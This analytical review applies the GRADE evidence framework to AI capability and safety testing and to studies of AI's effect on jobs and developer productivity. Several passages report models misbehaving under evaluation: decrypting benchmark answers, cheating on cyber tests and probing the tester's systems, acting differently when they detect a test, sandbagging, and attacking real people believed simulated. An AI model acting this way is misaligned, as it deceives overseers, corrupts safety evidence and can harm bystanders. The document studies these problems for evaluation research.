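Developers train language models on large amounts of public text, and test questions and their answers are often public too. A model can then reproduce an answer it was supposed to work out. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes a capability look greater than it is.

A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python software. The model receives a report and the unrepaired code, writes a repair, and succeeds if the code then passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and scores on it became a standard part of new model announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting them, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

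OpenAI had one of its models question three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks. In one case Google's model was given only the task's identification number. This is good evidence that the training data included some of the problems, but it does not show how much that raised the models' scores. As a rough indication, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If it solved all 31 from memory, that added 6.2 percentage points to its score. The best score by any model had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

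Answers can also leak during the test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, but some of its answers appear in academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, and a model can come across them while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

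In a test of conduct rather than ability, contamination may have the opposite effect and make a hazard look smaller than it is. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that what models learn about tests during training may make them act more safely, even when they never mention a test.

### Faulty graders

Software grades many AI tests, and it can pass wrong answers or fail correct ones. OpenAI's audit found graders that were too strict. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 coding problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one test required a function name that the problem description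 never mentioned, so a correct fix without that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 kept failing. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, and nobody audited the other 362 in the same way. If those 82 were unsolvable without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most about 84%, so the best score of 80.9% was already close to that limit. Flawed problems held scores down while leaked answers pushed them up, and reviewers can't assume that the two errors cancelled out, because nobody has measured either.

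Graders can also be too lenient and accept a result that the model got by cheating. UK AISI built a monitor to look for cheating in its capability tests, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. In one cyber test, which was impossible to solve because the testers had set it up wrongly, the model kept trying to cheat. It even ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. A reviewer who has only the final score cannot tell whether the model passed by cheating, so the checklist should include whether anyone read the transcripts.

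### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is how testers bring out what a model can do. They write better prompts, supply tools, allow more attempts or pay for more computing. Too little elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, show the problem with computing budgets. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a marked improvement over earlier models on multi-step simulated attacks. According to a summary on the AppSec Adventures blog (2026), performance rose with the budget up to 100 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and kept improving beyond that. When performance is still rising with the budget, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. It would be useful to add to the checklist whether the results had levelled off when the testers stopped.

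How hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on the claim being rated. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, agreed after meetings in 2025 that testers may aim for either a model's best performance or its performance in expected use. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the choice should depend on the test's purpose. Under GRADE, that choice would be part of the intervention in the PICO question. A test with ordinary prompts might be right for a claim about ordinary users but would be badly biased for a claim about a determined attacker.

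Extra effort does not help if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Much of what they know about it comes from reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, according to *Evaluation Awareness* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

### Models that recognise a test

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Needham and colleagues (2025) showed that models can often tell when they are being tested. They asked models whether a given interaction was an evaluation, but a model that answers correctly when asked may not have noticed while it was doing the task.

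Newer models often raise, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the institute's finding that in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which the model considers the same question with real users. A model that did so in nearly every conversation might behave the same way in tests and in real use.

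A model's written reasoning may leave out much of this awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internals are public. A simple statistical classifier could use each model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real users' messages, scoring above 0.7 for every model (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written answers showed no sign that it suspected a test. Part of the classifier's success may come from style, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary chat. Even so, a reviewer can't assume that a model failed to notice a test just because its answers don't mention one.

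Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by a researcher at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reported that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested, and less when they strengthened it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while cheating by its predecessor fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on a single task, and calls it tentative.

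By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed a test's purpose wrongly. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. This may also explain why Fable 5.2 cheated less, because the added line mentioned the benchmark's purpose as well as its existence.

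A model can do real damage if it wrongly guesses that its targets are simulated. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

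### Why a model differs from an unblinded patient

Patients who know they are getting the real drug may feel better, or report that they do. Trials control for this by giving a comparison group a placebo that looks the same. Any effect of being in a trial is then present in both groups and cancels out when they are compared. A test of a model's conduct often has no comparison group, because the result is a single rate, such as how often the model cheats. If being tested changes the model's behaviour, the measured rate includes the whole change.

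The outcomes also differ, because a test of conduct measures what the model chooses to do, and awareness of the test can affect that directly. In a clinical trial, knowing about a treatment can change how a patient describes pain, but it has much less influence on whether the patient dies. The claim being rated is also about what happens outside testing. Patients take the same pill during a trial as they would afterwards, but a model that can spot a test meets a different situation once people start to use it.

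Reviewers also can't deal with this by asking the model. A trial team can ask patients which treatment they thought they had received and judge from the answers whether the blinding worked, but Heidari and colleagues found that a model's written answers are a poor guide to its internal signals.

### Designs that reduce the problem

Experimenters can adjust a model's internal activity so that it behaves as if it were talking to a real user. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted it so that it behaved in a test as it did with users. They knew the correct result because they had created the behaviour themselves, but nobody has that reference for an ordinary model. The adjustment also requires access to the model's internals and can break the model. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, strong adjustments sometimes produced empty answers.

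OpenAI has tried to make testing more like real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking real conversations with a recent model, removing identifying details and running a new model on them before its release. Because the prompts come from real users, they should contain fewer clues that a test is under way. But those users were talking to an earlier model, so the conversations won't include uses that only the new model makes possible.

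*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that any measure of test awareness needs checking against behaviour in real use. This check is feasible for common and minor faults, as Hsu and Arnesen's comparison shows. For catastrophic behaviour, nobody wants to collect the real-world data. No design yet corrects for test awareness the way a placebo corrects for a patient's expectations.

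One outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. The stockings review similarly gave no estimate for deaths.

### Rating the claim that the bias favours

Health reviewers did not rate down the malaria trials of primaquine for lack of blinding, because the likely bias would have worked against the result. By the same reasoning, each kind of bias in an AI test should lower certainty only in the claim it makes easier to reach.

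| Flaw in the test | Effect on the result | Claim to rate down |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the training data | Ability looks greater | The model can do it |
| Grader rejects correct work | Ability looks smaller | The model cannot do it |
| Grader accepts cheating | Ability looks greater | The model can do it |
| Weak elicitation | Ability looks smaller | The model cannot do it |
| Model recognises a test of its conduct | Conduct usually looks better | The model will not do it |
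| Model mistakes the purpose, or thinks people are simulated | Conduct may look worse | The model will do it |

If a model fails to complete a simulated attack on a small budget, the budget is a serious reason to doubt that the model is incapable of the attack, but it is no reason to doubt a success. The same test could therefore give fairly high certainty about a danger when the result is positive and low certainty about safety when it is negative. In partial support of this, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation, though Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason not to treat it as conclusive.

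### Developers control what outsiders learn

Even a perfectly run test can mislead if other tests go unreported. In AI, developers control much of what others can test and publish. Apollo Research (2026) notes that several companies give outside evaluators access to models before release, but do so voluntarily. Evidence from real use is even harder to get. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that such evidence is less vulnerable to evaluation awareness, but that outsiders generally can't see it because users' conversations are private.

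Evaluators who get access to a model before release may test a different version from the one released. UK AISI first examined an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and, according to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, later learned that the final version had substantially different abilities. A GRADE reviewer would need to know which version each result came from.

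Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested influenced a choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% or less for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the safety results even roughly. Omissions like this are more serious when a report relies on developers' own evidence, as Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN Panel's report for doing.

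Missing results may bias the evidence in different directions. Companies benefit from high scores on ordinary abilities and low rates of bad behaviour, so low scores and bad behaviour are the most likely to go unreported. Companies may also withhold findings about a dangerous ability for good reason, since publishing the method could help attackers. The International Network lists what to share and what to withhold among its open questions. Companies sometimes publish findings against their own interest. OpenAI discredited a benchmark it had created, and Anthropic described its own model decrypting test answers.

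GRADE reviewers may call publication bias "strongly suspected" without proof of a missing study. In AI, they would probably reach that judgment about nearly every result that a developer produced, and a deduction that applies almost everywhere doesn't help readers tell strong evidence from weak.

### What a register of tests would need

Medicine's main defence against selective reporting is to have researchers publicly register each trial and its main outcome before the trial begins. Anyone can later see which trials were never published and which outcomes changed. This is how researchers could identify the unpublished antidepressant trials. The novice trial in biology also registered its main outcome in advance, so registration can already work for experiments on people.

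For tests of models, the nearest thing to clinical trial registration is the International Network's agreement that evaluators should state what they are testing for before they run a test, and should describe each test and its elicitation separately. This improves the tests that get reported but doesn't reveal unreported tests. Before testing starts, a true equivalent would record the exact model version, whether its safeguards are on, the tests and their main outcome, the tools and budget, and the scoring rules. The developer would then have to report a result for every entry, including results that it could share only with a government.

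Such a register would be harder to run for AI tests than for medical trials, for two reasons. Public test questions end up in training data, so the register could publish a description of the test while an outside body held the questions. AI tests are also much quicker to repeat than large drug trials, so a developer can secretly run a model through a benchmark many times and then register the version of the test it likes best. Outsiders would need to see logs of all the runs, including unregistered ones, and developers have commercial reasons to refuse.

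### A machine-learning review that adapted GRADE

The review by Mai and colleagues applies these domains to machine-learning studies. It covers 2,289 studies of routing, the choice of which part of a model, which model or which AI agent should handle a request. The review rates engineering claims, such as whether a method improves quality or saves computing, rather than hazards. However, it shows which parts of GRADE the reviewers had to replace.

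Their bias checklist has six parts:

- whether the comparison was fair
- whether the researchers repeated their runs
- whether they reported both quality and efficiency
- whether the routing itself caused the improvement
- whether test data had leaked
- whether others could reproduce the work

A fixed rule then computes an overall verdict, which put 38% of the studies with comparisons at high risk and 51% at low risk.

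The rule for rating overall risk of bias uses only the checklist's parts on fair comparison, complete reporting and cause, so a study whose test answers had leaked could still count as low risk. This matters because 95% of the studies built on pretrained language models did not address contamination. In a pilot on 48 studies, two independent assessments gave the same overall verdict 77% of the time. The reviewers revised the checklist after an earlier version showed low agreement, and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere.

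Selective reporting was also common. Efficiency results were missing from 397 studies whose methods added computing or claimed to save it, and 184 studies showed results only for selected settings. The reviewers could not use the usual statistical check for missing studies because these studies did not report comparable effect sizes, so they compared studies that named a journal or conference with those that did not. Studies that named one reported better quality somewhat more often (78.8% against 73.5%). This fits a preference for publishing favorable results, though better work may also be easier to publish.

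The reviewers adapted GRADE's five reasons for rating down certainty. They started descriptive findings, such as how routing systems are built, at high certainty. They started claims that one approach beats another at low, because the studies are observational and each used its own baseline. One comparative claim ended at low, namely that within a single model, studies of methods that blend several components more often report better quality and less often report computing savings. The other comparative claims, including the claim that fixes for one kind of routing would work for another, ended at very low.

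The published table of ratings follows a different rule. According to its caption, ratings start at high and drop one level for each serious concern. The finding about blended components has two such concerns, risk of bias and indirectness, which would lower it from high to low, the rating the reviewers gave. Starting from low, it would have dropped to very low. The reviewers' ratings therefore seem to follow the caption rather than the method they describe. The reviewers also found that leaving out all 839 studies at high risk of bias did not change the direction of any effect. Under GRADE's practice, that could justify relying on the remaining studies and not rating down for risk of bias, if the checklist could be trusted to find the biased studies.

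## Inconsistent and imprecise results

Fair tests can still be too small to settle a question, or can disagree with each other. GRADE covers these problems under imprecision and inconsistency, which carry over to AI more easily than its other domains because the reviewer mostly does arithmetic on estimates and their intervals, and that arithmetic is the same for patients and test questions. Counting independent observations and studies is harder in AI than in medicine, where it is usually obvious what one patient or one trial is. A hundred AI test questions may provide far fewer than a hundred independent observations, and three published results may amount to one study.

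### How precise a test score is

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of similar questions. A score then has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. For a score p on n pass-or-fail questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, so the 95% interval is 50% plus or minus about 10 points.

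The formula assumes that every question is separate evidence. But tests often include families of questions, such as several about one passage, and a model that gets one right tends to get the others right too. Suppose the 100 questions form 20 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers in the same family. (At 0, knowing one answer would not help predict the other four, and at 1 the model would always get all five right or all five wrong.) The variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the test is only as precise as one with about 33 (100/3) independent questions. The interval widens to about 17 points either way.

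Correcting the confidence interval can change a GRADE rating. Suppose a panel considers an ability dangerous once a model scores 65%, and is rating its certainty that this model scores lower. The simple interval ends at 60%, so the panel doesn't rate down for imprecision. The corrected interval extends to 67%, past the threshold, so the panel rates down one level.

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. Miller, who works at Anthropic, ran the company's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for families of questions about the same passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 and a test about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error was only 1.10 times as large, so a reviewer can't apply a standard correction and needs the results for each family.

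Testers can also run the same questions more than once. This averages out the variation in a model's answers from run to run, but not the variation due to which questions happen to be on the test. In an example of Miller's with questions of evenly spread difficulty, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance. On the same assumption, six runs of the 100-question test (without families) would narrow the interval from 9.8 points either way to 6.5, and no number of runs would bring it below 5.7.

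How much imprecision matters depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Estimates of general accuracy have wider uncertainty intervals, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark but not on similar questions in general. Hazard claims nearly always concern more than the benchmark's own questions, so reviewers should ask for the wider interval.

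Comparing two models takes more data than scoring one. If one model scores 50% and another 60% on separate sets of 100 questions, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so chance could explain it. If both models answer the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to 9.7 points, and the interval around the difference just excludes zero. *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing a software library for such comparisons, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

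### When nothing goes wrong

Safety tests often find no failures, and the simple formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. It is better to ask how high the true rate could be, as with the stockings trials that recorded no deaths. A model that failed in 1% of trials would get through 300 independent trials without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so 300 clean trials are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials.

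For a rare but severe harm, 1% is a very high rate. If a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. A panel that could accept one failure in a million would need about three million trials with no failures. Core GRADE has a related idea, the "optimal information size", which is the number of patients a well-planned trial would need, though it is used mainly to check implausibly large effects. For AI safety claims, it would make sense to work out the required number of trials before testing starts.

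Guyatt and colleagues suggest deciding whether to rate down one or two levels for imprecision by asking whether "likely" or "may" is the more suitable wording. After 300 trials without a failure, a reviewer could say at most that the model may fail less than once in a million tasks. That points to rating down two levels, which lowers certainty from high to low before the reviewer considers anything else.

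Dependence between trials also makes the results less precise. If the 300 trials are 60 scenarios run five times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, there are really only 60 observations and the limit rises to about 5%. For a claim about leading models in general, each model counts as one observation, so there are even fewer. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in the four models they tested. Even if those four were a random draw from all leading models, the result would be compatible with sabotage in about half of all leading models.

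More trials narrow the interval only for the conditions tested. Suppose an agent comes across an administrator's password in 1 of every 20 real tasks and misuses it 40% of the time, but no test scenario includes one. The real failure rate is 2%, twice the 1% upper limit calculated from 300 clean trials. Three million more trials without a password would lower the calculated limit to one in a million and leave the real rate at 2%. GRADE would treat the missing scenario as indirectness, because no interval can reflect it.

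### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the early evidence "mixed and institution-dependent" because the US and Danish employment data differ. To a GRADE reviewer, this looks like inconsistency. In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025) tell reviewers to check how far apart the estimates are, whether their confidence intervals overlap, and whether they fall on the same side of the chosen threshold. The US and Danish data could differ because of setting, date or method.

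The US data come from ADP, which runs payroll for one in six American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) compared occupations by how exposed their work is to AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had a 13% relative decline in employment, after controls for shocks to individual firms. The economists' August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, reported that on a simpler measure the gap was 15% in the data to July 2025 and 19% by June 2026.

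The 19% is the relative gap in employment between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs that disappeared. Since November 2022, employment at ages 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is 19% below parity, and about half of that gap comes from growth in the comparison group.

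For Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to government records.

| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ADP payroll records | 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces |
| Comparison | More exposed and less exposed occupations | Chatbot adopters and non-adopters in the same occupations |
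| Data end | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Result | Young workers in exposed occupations are 19% behind | Average effects on earnings and hours are no larger than 2% |

Setting is a weak explanation for the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard report that Danish workers took up chatbots at about the same rate as American workers, and that hiring and firing cost employers about as little in Denmark as in the United States. They also found that early-career employment fell in exposed occupations in Denmark, but that the employers that had adopted chatbots didn't drive the decline.

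The difference in dates may explain part of the size of the gap, since the Danish data stop 18 months before the newest US figures and the US gap was still widening. But it can't explain why the Danish data show a decline when occupations are compared and no difference between adopters and non-adopters. The choice of comparator can explain this. The two studies use different comparators, so in GRADE's terms they address different PICO questions. This explanation is fairly well supported because the Danish study made both comparisons, and under Core GRADE comparisons within a study are far more convincing than comparisons between studies.

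These findings don't settle whether AI or something else caused the decline. The US gap shrinks when the economists account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But the gap persists when they exclude technology firms or control for interest rates. The economists call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

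The other possibility is that AI affected adopters and non-adopters alike, for example because firms without chatbots also hired fewer juniors in anticipation. The Danish design would miss such an effect because it measures only the difference between the two groups. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that these spillovers are small, partly because the 11 occupations they studied kept a steady 20% of the economy's hours and earnings. But that share seems to cover workers of all ages, so it could hold steady even if younger workers' share fell.

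Other American studies also disagree, and differences in setting can't explain why. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Johnston and Makridis found that exposure to AI was associated with higher employment across whole sectors in data through 2024. Tucker found less hiring of early-career workers in exposed industries, though some of that trend may also predate ChatGPT. The results may well be compatible, since a sector's total employment can grow while it hires fewer early-career workers.

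A reviewer would probably split the evidence into three questions. The first is whether young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind. This is a question of association, so the evidence starts at high certainty, and the US and Danish results agree on the direction. The second is whether a firm's adoption of chatbots changes its employment. This is a causal question, and the Danish study offers precise evidence of little or no effect up to the end of 2024, although that evidence starts at low certainty. The third is whether AI caused the decline among the young, and certainty there would be low at best. These two studies give little support to the Panel's term "institution-dependent".

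### Models, prompts and tools

In medicine, the relative effect of a treatment seldom differs much between older and younger patients, for example, so Core GRADE puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that it does. For AI, it seems more reasonable to expect differences, because two models are more like two drugs than two patients. Bengio and colleagues also describe capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems can do some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Tools and computing budgets also change results. These differences are usually real, and a tester can easily confirm them by running both models or both set-ups on the same questions. If the results differ, each model or set-up should get its own rating.

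However, a reviewer can split questions too finely. Core GRADE never rates down a single study for inconsistency, so a reviewer who treats every combination of model, prompt and tool as a separate question will never find any inconsistency. To prevent this, Core GRADE has reviewers name a few possible explanations for inconsistency in advance, ideally no more than three, and predict the direction of each one's effect. The same safeguard would work for AI tests.

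It also helps to ask whether anyone can choose the factor. An attacker can choose the model and the tools, so an average across them is of little use to a defender. But someone making an ordinary request doesn't know which of two equivalent wordings will make an agent misbehave. The interval should include that variation, and a tester can treat the wordings like families of related questions. Results count as inconsistent only when two groups run the same model with the same tools on the same kind of task, get clearly different results, and can't find out why.

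I², the usual statistic for inconsistency, needs more caution here than in medicine. It is the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain, and it can be misleadingly high when the studies have narrow confidence intervals. If a model scores 80% on one test of 10,000 independent questions and 83% on another, I² is about 97%. But if the panel's threshold is 50%, both results support the same conclusion, and the panel has no reason to rate down for inconsistency.

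### When a second test is a second study

Suppose three groups each run the same 100-question test on the same model, and each reports about 50%. Under Miller's assumption about difficulty, the pooled result has an interval of 7.3 points either way. Treating the runs as 300 different questions would give 5.7 points, which is too narrow because there are only 100 questions, each run three times. Pooling also doesn't correct errors that all three groups share. Every company that reported a score on SWE-bench Verified used the same faulty tests, so agreement between companies couldn't reveal the fault.

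What a second test adds depends on what the second group changed:

| What the second group changes | What agreement makes less likely |
|---|---|
| Only the staff and computers | A mistake in running the first test |
| Prompts, tools and budget | A result that depends on one set-up |
| The grader | A fault in the grading |
| The questions, written afresh | Leaked answers, faulty questions or a lucky selection |

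This table is inferred from how GRADE treats trials and is not a published rule. Medical reviewers count several articles about the same patients as one study. By analogy, several runs of one benchmark on one model should count as one study that has been checked. In the labour research, the 2025 paper, its 2026 revision and Stanford's monthly dashboard should likewise count as one source, because they all rely on ADP's records. Tucker's work is a second source because it uses US government data, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say it shows broadly consistent patterns. The Danish records are a third source.

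New questions are the best check on the first score, but their results are the hardest to interpret. If the second group writes its own questions and gets a different score, the first score may have been wrong, or the new questions may measure a slightly different ability. The group could run several models on both sets to find out which. If all the models score lower on the new set by a similar amount, the new questions are probably harder. If one model's score drops much further than the others', leaked answers to the first set are a more likely explanation.

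## Indirectness and evidence that goes out of date

A large, fair test can still answer a different question from the one a government is asking. GRADE calls this indirectness. According to *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), directness depends on how researchers carried out the study. If they hoped to recruit patients of every kind but enrolled mostly low-risk ones, the trial is direct evidence only about low-risk patients.

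Most of the doubt about AI hazard claims comes from indirectness. Testers can deal with leaked answers, faulty graders and small samples by running a better test, but even a perfect test of today's model is only indirect evidence about future models.

Indirectness is easy to confuse with inconsistency. If reviewers have trials in both younger and older patients, they can compare the results to see whether the effect differs. If nearly all the trials enrolled younger patients and the panel is asking about older ones, reviewers have to reason from biology or from similar diseases, which Guyatt and colleagues consider less secure. Testers can compare existing AI models directly, but they can only reason about a model that nobody has built.

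### Four places where a study can miss the question

The table covers the four elements of a PICO question. Its first three columns follow *Core GRADE 5*, and the last is an inference about AI.

| Element | Example in medicine | Chance that reviewers rate down | The same gap in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Trials in adults, a question about children | Low | Volunteers try the model, but the public or attackers will use it |
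| Intervention | An older device or a different dose | Intermediate | Testers examine one model, and people use another or a later one |
| Comparator | A placebo, or an outdated rival drug | Substantial | The comparison is with no AI, or with last year's alternatives |
| Outcome | Bone density instead of fractures | High | A benchmark score instead of harm |

Reviewers rarely rate down for differences between patients, but a person's skill affects both how much help they need from AI and how well they use it. The trial in which novices attempted laboratory work is therefore a poor guide to what a trained virologist would gain.

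The intervention in a study can differ from the one of interest in how people use it, as well as in what it is. A trial in Norway, Poland and Sweden allocated more than 84,000 people to receive an invitation to colonoscopy screening or no invitation. The invitation cut the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years, but many of those invited never went. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated that the reduction among people who were screened was 45%, or about 6 per 1,000. The first figure is more useful to a health ministry planning a programme, and the second to a patient deciding whether to go. Trials of access to AI have the same ambiguity, because the effect of giving a model to a group of people, some of whom barely use it, is relevant to policy on ordinary users but understates what a determined attacker could get out of it.

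A comparison is less useful when a better alternative to the comparator already exists. Of 49 trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, seven began enrolling patients into a control group after another trial had shown a better treatment. AI studies usually compare people who use AI with people who don't, and the second group is getting harder to find. Marginal risk, however, depends on how much risk a new model adds beyond that of the models people can already download.

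Guyatt and colleagues illustrate indirect outcomes with the calcium and phosphate disturbances of advanced kidney disease, which can lead to fractures. A trial that measures only phosphate levels is very indirect evidence about fractures, so they would lower the rating by two levels. Bone density predicts fractures better, so lowering it by one level may be enough. The decision depends on how likely the outcome patients care about is to change when the substitute measure changes.

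### The developer trial of 2025

The best test of how these gaps work in practice is a trial of programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, who had worked on their project for an average of five years. Earlier studies tended to find that AI helps less experienced workers most, and few had looked at people this skilled.

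The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, averaging two hours each. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded how long each task took, including changes made after another developer reviewed the work.

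Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economics experts predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

A GRADE reviewer in July 2025 would have started this evidence at high because the tasks were randomly assigned. Nobody was blinded, and the developers timed themselves, but they believed both before and after the study that AI made them faster, so any bias in their records probably favoured AI. The primaquine trials avoided a deduction for the same reason. The confidence interval also excludes zero. The weak point was the choice of tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant described holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without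 AI, and leaving out large open-ended projects, where the speedup might have been greater. A reviewer who took off one level for this would have reached moderate certainty that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed these developers down.

That claim is narrow. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. Many of the likely causes were specific to mature projects and people who knew them well. The researchers also warned that future models might speed up developers in the same setting.

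By contrast, a Google trial from the year before, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), found a speedup. It randomised 96 of the company's engineers on one complex task, and three AI features cut the time by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide. The engineers, the tools and the kind of task all differed from those in the later trial, so both results can be right. Paradis and colleagues cautioned that an effect found with internal Google tools in the summer of 2024 might not hold for other tools or later dates.

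### The follow-up and its selection problem

METR, which ran the 2025 trial, began another in August of that year with newer tools. The new trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR reported that the results had become an unreliable measure of how much AI helps.

| | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
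| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More declined to take part, because the study would have forbidden AI on half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said it would be painful to be assigned "no AI" for a job that took 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

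An invented example shows how much this can affect a result. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and halves the time on the other five, so the total falls from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the developer holds back four of the tasks on which AI helps, the six tasks left in the trial take 60 hours by hand and 55 with AI, a saving of about 8%. Randomising those six tasks perfectly does not correct the estimate, because the trial still excludes most of the tasks on which AI helps.

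Problems also arose after the tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. Others ran AI agents on one task while working on another, so they could not easily say how long either had taken.

The shift from 19% longer to 18% shorter is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the two estimates are treated as independent, which is only roughly right, the time ratio fell by about 31% (0.82 ÷ 1.19 = 0.69), with an interval from about 5% to 50%. METR believes that the selection hides some of the speedup, in which case the true shift was larger. However, some of the shift may not be real, because only 10 of the original 16 developers came back and they may have chosen different kinds of tasks.

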